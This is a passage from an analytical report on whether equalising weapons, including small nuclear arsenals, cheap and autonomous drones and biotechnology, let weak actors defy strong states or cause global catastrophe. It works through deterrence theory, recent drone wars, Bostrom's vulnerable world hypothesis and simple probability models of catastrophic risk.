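Once the attacker's expected loss is clearly greater than V, extra warheads on either side do little to change whether an invasion makes sense. Russia could still do far more physical damage than France. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates for 2025 that Russia has about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile and France about 290.

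French doctrine rests on this principle, as Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome* explains. Charles de Gaulle is said to have remarked, crudely, that nobody lightly attacks people who can kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill 800 million French, supposing there were that many. France also built shorter-range nuclear missiles to test whether an attacker meant to threaten its vital interests before it committed itself to a strategic strike. This was an attempt to raise p, because a government is more likely to take a step that falls short of suicide.

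Even on Gallois's account, a national nuclear force deters an aggressor only in quite exceptional circumstances, when the weaker country faces destruction or servitude. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Neither attack threatened the nuclear state's survival, and Britain and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

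### Waltz, Sagan and the control of small arsenals

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that governments start wars when they expect to win with acceptable losses, and that they often misjudge this, as several did in 1914. In his view, nuclear weapons make the likely losses obvious even to governments with poor judgement. A new nuclear state does not have to match its enemy's arsenal, because the enemy can't be sure of destroying every warhead, and one or two surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. Waltz expected new nuclear states to be at least as careful as the old ones, since mistakes are more dangerous for weak countries and their rulers want to survive. He preferred nuclear weapons to spread slowly rather than quickly, so that everyone had time to adjust.

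Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that Waltz had described states that act sensibly, but the people who handle nuclear weapons work in military organisations with their own habits and interests. Officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do, and in some new nuclear states no civilian can overrule them. They may also fail to protect their missiles from a first strike, and a small arsenal deters only if some of it can survive one.

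He also worried about accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a near-accident in the United States, then the richest and most experienced nuclear power. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth shot at a bear climbing the fence, taking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm set off alarms at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer stopped them on the runway by flashing his car's headlights.

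Sagan's objection applies most strongly to small, frightened states, where Gallois's argument is most attractive. Unlike a big country, which can keep submarines at sea, a poor one has to protect its few warheads by hiding them, moving them around and keeping them ready. Each of those measures makes theft, accident or unauthorised use more likely. In 2011 *The Atlantic* reported that Pakistan was moving nuclear weapons by road in ordinary-looking vans to hide them from the United States and India, which Pakistan denied.

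The argument between Waltz and Sagan remains unsettled. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as Waltz would predict, but only nine states have them, and some have had them for only a few decades. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, and again for four days in May 2025. Waltz's supporters can point out that both conflicts stayed limited, while Sagan's can argue that Pakistan's generals planned the Kargil operation partly because they thought the bomb made it safe. Both readings are reasonable, and it would take many more crises to choose between them.

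### The fissile-material barrier

Gallois accepted that his argument implied more countries should have the bomb, and he saw the risk in that. He thought the risk was manageable because nuclear weapons do not appear by "spontaneous generation", and a country needs an economic, industrial and intellectual base before it can build even a few. He added, much less convincingly, that a country with such a base must have leaders who understand what the weapons are for.

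He was right that nuclear weapons require a large industry. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, and weapons programmes usually aim to raise that share to about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one bomb. Producing that much takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and, with the early type of centrifuge that Iran long relied on, roughly 6,000 machines running for a year. Inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies look for plants like that.

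Even a poor state can get over this barrier. North Korea, whose economy is a small fraction of the size of South Korea's, tested its first bomb in 2006 and had around 50 warheads by January 2025, by SIPRI's estimate. But it had reactors, mines, an army to guard them and a government that could let its people go hungry for decades while it paid for all this. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was extremely rich for a small group and bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, apparently to mine uranium, but it never came close to building a bomb.

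The entry threshold for nuclear weapons lies somewhere between the resources of a rich sect and those of a poor state, so the bomb has acted as an equaliser for some governments but not for any small group. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without this barrier in his "easy nukes" thought experiment.) A small group would have to steal finished material or receive it from a state, which is one more reason to take Sagan's point about weak control seriously.

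### Cheap drones and precise mass

Drones have a much lower barrier to entry. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for the use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) argue that both states and non-state groups will now be able to field such weapons. For most of the previous half-century, accurate weapons were expensive, and armies that wanted large numbers had to accept weapons that usually missed.

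Ukraine has made the most extensive use of small drones that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. They cost about $500 each, and the government planned to buy some 4.5 million in 2025. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60–80% of them failed to reach their targets, yet drones accounted for roughly two-thirds of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Even if it takes 20 drones to disable a $3 million tank, they cost only $10,000 in total. Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, although mines, artillery, Western aid and Russian mistakes also helped limit its gains.

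On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones at Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. It had smuggled the drones into Russia in the roofs of wooden cabins carried on lorries. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft. American officials thought that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed, which would still be a serious loss, since Russia no longer makes most of the bombers involved. The operation took a state intelligence agency about 18 months to prepare.

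The Houthi movement, the weaker side in the Red Sea conflict, began attacking merchant ships with drones and missiles in November 2023. By the end of 2024 it had attacked more than 100 ships and sunk two, and traffic through the Suez Canal had fallen by more than half. American destroyers fired interceptors costing about $2 million each at drones worth a few thousand dollars, and in April 2024 the navy secretary said the fleet had used almost $1 billion of munitions in the region. After seven weeks of heavier bombing in 2025, the United States accepted a truce that covered its own ships. The Houthis sank two more merchant ships that July.

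That is a strong case of a weaker party getting its way, but the Houthis are not a small group as this report uses the term. They govern most of Yemen's population, collect taxes and receive missiles from Iran.

Iran used the same method on a larger scale after the American and Israeli attack of February 2026. Its Shahed-136 drone can fly up to 2,000 km and costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. The United Arab Emirates said on 2 March that Iran had already aimed 689 drones at it. At $35,000 each, the drones cost about $24 million. Firing one Patriot at each would have cost almost $2.8 billion, or 114 times as much.

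The cost ratio is less decisive than it looks, because the United States spent about 126 times as much on its military as Iran did in 2024, according to SIPRI. It could have paid for all the interceptors with a slightly smaller share of its budget than Iran spent on the drones. An interceptor is also worth its price if it saves a radar or a barracks that would cost more to replace. The supply of interceptors was a tighter limit than their cost. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025, fewer than the number of drones Iran sent at one country in the first days of the war. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in the war's second week that Iran's barrages had strained defences across the region but had not stopped the bombing of Iran.

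Smaller organisations have had tactical successes. The Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but still lost the city. In August 2025 a Colombian armed group used a drone against a police helicopter, and at least twelve officers died. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects attacks with autonomous weapons within a few years, because terrorists can accept crude targeting that an army would reject. Fishman discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI firms, but his forecast is restrained. He expects small groups to gain the ability to hit chosen targets from a distance, and treats killing on a catastrophic scale as a separate danger.

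### What happens when the strong build drones too

Precise mass favours the weaker side mainly until the stronger side starts buying it too. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, analyses the change using Lanchester's laws. Under the square law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so once both sides buy the same weapons, the side that can buy more of them has the advantage.

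Suppose a rich country has ten times the budget of a poor one.

- If the rich country buys systems at $4 million each and the poor one buys drones at $40,000, the poor one has ten times as many units. The rich country needs systems 100 times as effective just to draw.
- If the rich country buys the $40,000 drones as well, it has ten times as many as the poor one and is 100 times as strong.

The direction of this effect seems right, and events so far fit it, but the factor of 100 is not a forecast, because drones that dive into a trench do not fight duels in this way. Russia bought the Shahed design from Iran, built its own factories, and in 2026 was aiming to make up to 1,000 a day. By Ukraine's count, Russia launched more than 800 drones in a single night in September 2025. The United States copied the same drone within 18 months and first used its version against Iran. CNAS (2024), a report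 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that Ukraine had been unable to fully match Russia in the number and quality of larger military drones.

The same thing happened to rebels in Myanmar. Resistance forces drove the army out of many bases in late 2023, partly by dropping bombs from modified commercial drones. The army then bought large quantities of drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. The rebels had adopted drones sooner, but their advantage lasted perhaps a year or so.

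Defences have adapted too. Horowitz and Kahn say the war in Ukraine shows that defenders can often shoot down up to 80% of a barrage of long-range drones. Ukraine now shoots down some of them with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and half of them miss, each kill costs the defender $6,000, about a sixth of the price of a Shahed. Such interceptors could remove much of the attacker's cost advantage, at least until the attacker switches to a faster weapon.

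Some analysts go further and argue that drones only reproduce what advanced militaries could already do. The Hoover Institution describes this view but rejects it because cheap systems in Ukraine have inflicted heavy losses on a superior force. It also warns that low cost alone gives no advantage, since an army has to field, replace and adapt the weapons quickly. That requires factories and trained crews, which again favours organisations.

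### Three people and ten million drones

Stuart Russell's scenario, in which three people kill a million, would break this pattern, because autonomous weapons need no crews. In the version that Nautilus quotes, three lorries carry three million drones each, a total given as ten million although it is nine million. Only 5 or 10% of the drones find a target, so the toll could equally be half a million. Russell (2022) called the scenario speculative and imagined a slightly larger drone, carrying three grams of explosive, with a million packed into a shipping container. The same attack would need ten of these containers.

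The explosive would probably be lethal. A Swiss government centre tested a three-gram charge on a model of a head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. The main dispute is about the rest of the scenario. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who listed the assumptions behind *Slaughterbots*, the short film Russell helped to make about such weapons: governments mass-produce lethal micro-drones, no effective defence exists, terrorists obtain the drones, and they can organise a huge coordinated attack. Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

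Supply matters most, and Russell largely agrees. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he told the House of Lords that the software would spread whatever anyone did, and that the main question was whether non-state groups could get enough of the hardware. He doubted that the Islamic State could have set up a factory making millions of armed drones. It could convert civilian drones, but in such small numbers human pilots would do the job better. He fears that states will mass-produce armed drones, perhaps for as little as the £6 a landmine costs, and that these weapons will then leak into the arms trade as Kalashnikovs did.

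The death toll is the number of drones multiplied by the share that kill someone, so it is easy to see which assumption affects it most. The lower rows use invented figures.

| Drones released | Share that kill someone | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

Countermeasures could easily account for the difference between 10% and 1%. A drone an inch wide has a small battery and cannot open a door, so people who get indoors in the first few minutes would be fairly safe. Scharre suggested that chicken wire would stop it. In the film, larger drones blow holes in walls, but those take up more room in the lorry and cost more. Transport would also be difficult. The nearest real precedent for Russell's lorries is Ukraine's attack on the air bases, in which each lorry carried a few dozen drones, about a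 hundred-thousandth of the load he imagined. Ukraine's drones were much bigger and the crews had to hide them, but terrorists would have to hide theirs too.

Since 2019 the world has moved closer to Russell's scenario in one respect. Factories now make small attack drones by the million, and there is a serious possibility that some will leak out of military stocks after a war. Progress towards autonomy is less clear. A UN report in 2021 said that Turkish Kargu drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. Turkey's ambassador later denied that the weapon had ever been autonomous, although Russell kept copies of advertisements saying that it was. The drones in mass production are also far larger than the ones Russell described, human pilots still steer most of them, and armies at war use them up as fast as they arrive. The attack he imagined three men launching remains well out of reach,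 but an attack with hundreds of leaked or converted drones looks feasible for a capable group.

Russell calls such weapons "scalable" because an attack can grow smoothly from ten deaths to a hundred thousand. For the same reason, they would not make a small group as powerful as a state.

### From holding off a state to endangering the world

A weaker group can hold off a stronger opponent while killing very few people. Houthi attacks had killed around ten sailors by the end of 2025, and they diverted a large part of the trade between Europe and Asia for two years. A movement could do this many times without getting any closer to being able to cause a global catastrophe. Even a million deaths in New York would be about one in every 8,000 people in the world.

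Small nuclear arsenals are different, because a state with enough warheads to deter may also have enough to do worldwide harm. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war in which India and Pakistan dropped 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities would kill about 27 million people directly. Smoke from the fires would then cool the climate and could leave some 250 million people without food two years later. Other researchers think much less smoke would rise high enough to have this effect. If Xia's team is even partly right, each government that takes Gallois's advice and builds a force much larger than his one Danish submarine becomes another actor able to cause a catastrophe.

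Drones could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, by provoking a nuclear-armed state. The bombers that Ukraine hit in June 2025 had been launching conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they were also part of Russia's nuclear force. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on facilities that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones, and the damage to its deterrent was modest, since most of its warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines. If a country's only nuclear forces were a dozen bombers, a similar raid might look to its generals like the start of a disarming strike.

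## How does wider access turn into catastrophic risk?

Each new nuclear state adds one actor able to cause a catastrophe, but a technology that small groups could use might add thousands. Even if each group were very unlikely to use it in a given year, the chance that none ever did would shrink as the number of groups grew. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows whether such a technology exists.

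### The urn and the easy nuclear bomb

The best-known version of the argument is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once people have drawn a ball, they cannot put it back. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

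Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only an electric current sent through a metal object between two sheets of glass, instead of scarce uranium or plutonium.

Bostrom's alternative history changes one fact of physics and leaves human nature the same. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret further. If he convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists try to guess the reason, and some guess correctly. Scientists in other countries make the discovery for themselves. After a few cities have been destroyed, governments might find the political will to confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would already have hidden a supply. In Bostrom's optimistic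 ending, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can make a bomb.

The hypothesis itself is more general. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

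- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors want things like money, power and status, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

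Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts for over a decade.

Equalising weapons fall under what Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. (His other types include weapons that give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, which do not depend on wider access.) The more destructive a single use is, the less easy the technology has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions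 after a single release, it would count, because a weapon no harder to make than the bomb could then cause a global catastrophe.

### The argument as premises

Bostrom does not lay the type-1 argument out step by step. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Technological development continues.
2. It eventually produces a technology with which small groups, singly or in combination, can devastate civilisation.
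3. That technology comes within reach of many actors, because its entry cost falls and attempts at secrecy fail.
4. Some of those actors would use it.
5. Police, governments and defensive technology cannot reliably stop them all.
6. If many actors each have at least some fixed chance of acting in any year, independently of one another, the chance that none of them acts falls towards zero as actors and years accumulate.

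Devastation is therefore extremely likely in the long run, unless one of the first five premises becomes false. Those five are empirical and the sixth is mathematical, although whether real people meet its conditions is also an empirical question.

The second premise is the hardest to judge. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a rival to it, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two.

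Nielsen disputes one argument for a friendly world, that nature would by now have stumbled on any simple process that could destroy everything. He argues that chance has explored only a tiny share of possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand matter can search for dangerous ones deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, covered in grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts fires out. But a little oxygen and a strong enough spark would light the magnesium, which burns so hot that it would free more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry.

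The example shows that a vulnerable world could look safe to the people living in it, but gives no reason to think the Earth is such a world. Nielsen also points out that the answer depends on more than physics. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for instance, depends on what existing immune systems can cope with. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems right, and one can accept it while thinking the hypothesis is probably false.

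### Multiplying small chances

The sixth premise has a simple mathematical form. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used it to estimate how long civilisations last, as a possible explanation of why astronomers have found no others. Let n be the number of actors who could end civilisation and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. One actor gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, all n of them do with probability (1 − p)^n, and they keep it up for T years with probability (1 − p)^(nT). The chance of catastrophe within T years is therefore

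P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The exponent nT is the number of actor-years, so one actor with access for ten years counts the same as ten actors with access for one year. Sotos, a physician, includes in n only people who could carry out the whole attack, including delivering the weapon, so he puts n for nuclear weapons at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. His p covers every reason an actor might set the weapon off, including malice, stupidity and faulty design.

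Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, apply the same formula to 100 actors who each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The cumulative risk reaches 10% when 0.99999^(100T) falls to 0.9, where T is the number of years. This gives T = ln 0.9 / (100 × ln 0.99999), or about 105 years. The risk reaches 95% after about 3,000 years.

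When p is this small, only the product of n and p matters. The total risk is 0.001 a year for a hundred actors at one in 100,000, 10,000 actors at one in 10 million, or a million actors at one in a billion. Sotos uses the last two combinations as examples. He found about 1.56 million author names on papers about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, including about 180,000 that appeared on five or more papers. He thought a few innovations could quickly raise n to 10,000. If each of those 10,000 people had a one in 10 million chance per year of using the capability, the cumulative risk would reach 1% in about ten years. If a million people had the capability, each would have to be a hundred times less likely to use it to keep the risk at that level, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

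The author count is a weak basis for n. Sotos himself says that far fewer people engineer organisms, and nobody knows which technique, if any, would do what his model requires. He assumes the values of p. Two other sources try to estimate the yearly risk from evidence, and the answer depends heavily on the method.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate a 0.15% annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. That could rise to 1.0% if AI systems helped with attack plans and raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Over ten years, the risk would rise from 1.5% to almost 10%. The report equates the annual increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That toll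 is roughly a thousandth of what Bostrom means by devastation.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extrapolates from past attacks with chemical and biological weapons, in which each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack about three times rarer. If there is one attack a year and this pattern holds at every scale, the chance of an attack that kills more than 5 billion people is about one in 70,000 a year. The paper calls this method "naive", which is fair because no terrorist attack has come near that scale. The pattern also comes from a period when few people had access to dangerous biology, so it will be a poor guide if access widens.

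### When the number of actors keeps doubling

So far n has been constant. Suppose instead that it starts at 100 and doubles every two years, while p stays at 0.00001. The calculation below is this reference's own.

1. After t years there are n(t) = 100 × 2^(t/2) actors, which means 200 after two years and 3,200 after ten.
2. The number of actor-years up to year T is the integral of n(t) from 0 to T. This is A(T) = (200 / ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1), or about 288.5 × (2^(T/2) − 1).
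3. The chance of catastrophe by year T is P = 1 − (1 − p)^A(T). Rearranging gives the number of actor-years needed for any level of risk, A = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p). That is 10,536 for a 10% risk, 69,314 for 50% and 299,572 for 95%.
4. Solving step 2 for T gives T = 2 × log₂(1 + A / 288.5). The risk reaches 10% after about 10.5 years, 50% after about 16 and 95% after about 20.

An appendix to Sotos's paper already has a formula for converting waiting times with a constant n into waiting times with a growing n, and it produces the same figures. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

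| Number of actors, starting from 100 | Yearly chance per actor | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00001 | 105 | 693 | 2,996 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 0.00001 | 31 | 56 | 77 |
| Doubles every 2 years, stops at 1,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 73 | 304 |
| Doubles every 2 years without limit | 0.00001 | 10.5 | 16 | 20 |
| Doubles every 2 years without limit | 0.000001 | 17 | 22 | 27 |

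If the number of actors keeps doubling, p hardly affects the timing. Making every actor ten times less likely to attack delays the danger by less than seven years, because three or four more doublings cancel out the reduction. The growth assumption matters much more. If doubling stops once there are 1,000 actors, the 50% mark moves from year 16 to year 73. Doubling has to stop eventually, since at this rate the number of actors would exceed the world's population in about year 53. Sotos warns that his growth formula becomes nonsensical over long periods for this reason.

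### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin argue that catastrophic risk will climb from negligible to overwhelming within a few technological doublings, and that this "dangerous decade" could begin as early as the 2020s.

Their paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the authors' queries to each other and an equation made up only of question marks, and it ends with "What else?" In one query, an author asks "why we can't just substitute the n(t) function into the equation (1)". That would multiply the current number of actors by the number of years, which counts people who gained access in year 15 as if they had been a danger since year 1. In the example above, there are 25,600 actors after 16 years. Multiplying by 16 gives about 410,000 actor-years, but the true total is about 74,000. The draft also contains the correct formula, which multiplies together the chances of surviving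 each year, but its main graph and table use the shortcut.

The graph has two more errors. Its growth term, e^(0.5t), doubles every 1.4 years instead of the two years given in the text. It also starts from one actor instead of the hundred in the previous example, which lowers the risk. These errors happen to roughly cancel, so the draft's curve passes 50% in about year 17, close to the correct 16. But the curve is too steep. The risk in the draft's table climbs from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years, while with a real two-year doubling and a proper sum, the same climb takes about 16 years.

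The dates have even less support. The table matches the 1.4% figure with 2020 and the 98.7% figure with 2030, which would make the risk 37% by 2026, but it labels these years "for illustration only". Nothing in the model ties the 1.4% figure to 2020. The case for rapid growth relies on Moore's law, rising enrolment in machine-learning courses and the falling price of reading DNA, which is only one cost among many. None of these trends measures how many people could cause a global catastrophe.

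The draft correctly argues that if the number of capable actors grew exponentially for long enough, the world could go from apparent safety to serious danger within about twenty years, and a long record without disasters would be little reassurance. It criticises Sotos for assuming a constant n, but Sotos's revision that same month added growth.

### Equal, constant and independent chances

Some actors are more likely to attack than others, but this usually makes little difference to the total risk. For example, 100 actors who each have a 0.00001 probability of attacking are about as dangerous as one actor with a probability of 0.001 and 99 who would never attack. The exception is an actor whose probability of attacking (p) is close to 1. As Sotos notes, a single person who acquires the weapon in order to use it would cause the modelled catastrophe at once.

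Sotos describes his survival times as the best case for any given average p, but that holds only when p varies between actors, not when we are unsure of a p they all share. Suppose there is an even chance that every actor's p is 0.00002 and an even chance that it is zero, because no such weapon is possible. The average is still 0.00001, but with 100 actors the risk after 3,000 years is about 50% instead of 95%, and it never goes above 50%, no matter how many actors there are or how fast their number grows. Growth can turn a small risk into a near-certainty only if the second premise is true, so an estimate has to multiply the model's result by the chance that this premise is true.

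The average p will also probably change as access spreads. It could rise if the first hundred people are carefully vetted government scientists and those who come later are more dangerous. It could fall if the later arrivals are mostly people who own the equipment but could never carry out an attack. If the average p halves every time n doubles, the total risk stays at 0.001 a year.

Actors' decisions can fail to be independent in several ways. In the extreme case where all 100 actors would only ever act together, they are effectively one actor, and the risk over 3,000 years is about 3% instead of 95%. Actors may also imitate each other. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack on a city would give other people the idea. Imitation matters a great deal if it takes hundreds of attacks to end civilisation, as it might with easy nukes, but not if the first attack is enough.

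The most pessimistic assumption is probably that nobody learns from earlier attacks. Sotos leaves out near misses, and in his model no second event ever follows the first. But governments tightened their laws and police work within a few years of the first dynamite campaigns, when the bombs had killed very few people. Shovelain and Turchin discuss the possibility that a smaller catastrophe could serve as a warning, and cite an estimate that catastrophes too small to cause extinction are two or three times as likely as larger ones. If so, and if the two kinds occur independently, a smaller one comes first between 67% and 75% of the time. It might then halt technological growth or provoke much stricter controls before anyone can do worse. There would still be a chance of up to one in three that the larger kind came first, without that warning.

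Learning also has limits. Sotos argues that a defence has to be deployed as well as invented. In biology, this means detecting the attack, identifying the agent, and making and distributing a remedy before the disease spreads too far. New kinds of attack might also keep appearing. If there were a million of them and each took a year to counter, he points out, a civilisation could remain vulnerable for a million years even if it eventually countered every one. That is logically possible, but it assumes that each defence works against only one attack, and some, such as clean indoor air, would work against many.

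### Many smaller releases

Enough simultaneous attacks can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Turchin, Green and Denkenberger apply this idea to disease in *Artificial Multipandemic as the Most Plausible and Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk*. They accept that one pandemic is very unlikely to kill everyone, since even the worst might kill only half of humanity. But two such pandemics would leave a quarter alive, and m of them would leave 1/2^m. Starting from 10 billion people, 20 simultaneous pandemics would leave about 10,000 survivors, and Turchin et al. expect most of them to die in the chaos that followed. It would take 34 pandemics to bring the expected number of survivors below one.

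The number of survivors depends heavily on how deadly each disease is. If each killed 90% of people, seven simultaneous pandemics would leave about 1,000 survivors. If each killed 1%, the paper's figure for the 1918 influenza, a hundred would leave 3.6 billion and a thousand would leave around 400,000. Devastation in Bostrom's sense is much easier to reach than extinction, because 17 simultaneous pandemics that each killed 1% would kill more than 15% of the world's population.

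The arithmetic ignores interactions between the pandemics. Turchin and colleagues say this makes it a best case, since a person weakened by one infection is more likely to die of the next. But they also list interactions that would reduce deaths. A disease that quickly kills its hosts spreads less well, and diseases that spread by the same route kill the same well-connected people, so each leaves fewer carriers for the others. They count only about ten main routes of transmission, although they still think 20 to 40 sufficiently different pandemics would be possible. People would also presumably stay at home long before the twentieth disease reached them. It isn't clear which effects would dominate, so calling the model a best case is too strong.

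In the doubling example above, releases would not reach a rate of 17 a year until about year 28, when 1.7 million actors had access. About 49 releases would already have happened by then, so accidental clustering is unlikely to produce many pandemics at once without warning. A state or large organisation could do so much sooner by releasing a whole arsenal on one day, which Turchin and colleagues also consider, but that is a danger from the strong rather than the weak.

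They based their timetable on computer viruses, which went from rare to a widespread nuisance during the 1980s. They matched biotechnology in 2017 with computing in 1979 and suggested that a multipandemic could happen "as early as 2025", though they added that this was not a prediction. No multipandemic has occurred. The comparison is also more reassuring than their conclusion, because the internet did not crash, as they acknowledge, even though 17 million computer viruses were known by 2012.

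### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

All these models count actors who could complete an attack. Most people who try something difficult fail, and the weak fail more often than the strong. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the many poorly resourced actors in biology pose a greater risk than the few powerful, more competent ones.

*Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a chain of steps from intention to release, and an actor has to succeed at every step. The chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few powerful ones. In this model, if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, despite how few there are. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the more likely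 perpetrators.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors and 10 strong actors all try, and at any step each weak actor has a 30% chance of succeeding and each strong actor has a 95% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 270 | 8.6 |

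Strong actors account for nearly all the successes when there are ten steps, but when there are only three, weak actors succeed about 30 times as often as strong ones, even though nobody has become more skilful at any step. A kit or service that removes steps could therefore do more to equalise the two groups than training that makes people slightly better at each step.

Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds. If weak actors have only a one in 10,000 chance of completing one of the three steps, their expected number of successes falls from 270 to 0.09, and making the other two steps easier changes this little.

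Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology does have such a step, which is finding out how a genuinely new organism would behave outside the laboratory. He thinks this is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier stages, and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it much easier. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could produce a catastrophic agent, and that intelligence agencies should look for those actors' large research programmes instead of restricting thousands of ordinary biologists.

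Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute most of the danger to weak actors. Their main result is close to the reverse, so he disagrees with them less than he thinks. His multipliers are reasoned guesses, and he explicitly offers his theory as a substitute for missing data. If he is right about the hard step, n stays small in every model above, and the doubling never starts.

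Others think most of the risk comes from weak actors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, argues that past bioterrorism was rare and small-scale mostly because of technological limits, and predicts that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. Nelson has since warned against concentrating on such people. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes her and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, as saying that AI companies focus too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and that states and terrorist groups get too little scrutiny as a result. The two views are compatible if the chain of steps is still long today but could become much shorter.

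## How many people would use such power?

Very few people have ever tried to kill millions, and hardly anyone seems to have wanted to kill everybody. But if a weapon were easy enough to use, a handful of willing people might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and others could cause one by mistake.

### The apocalyptic residual and the doomsday button

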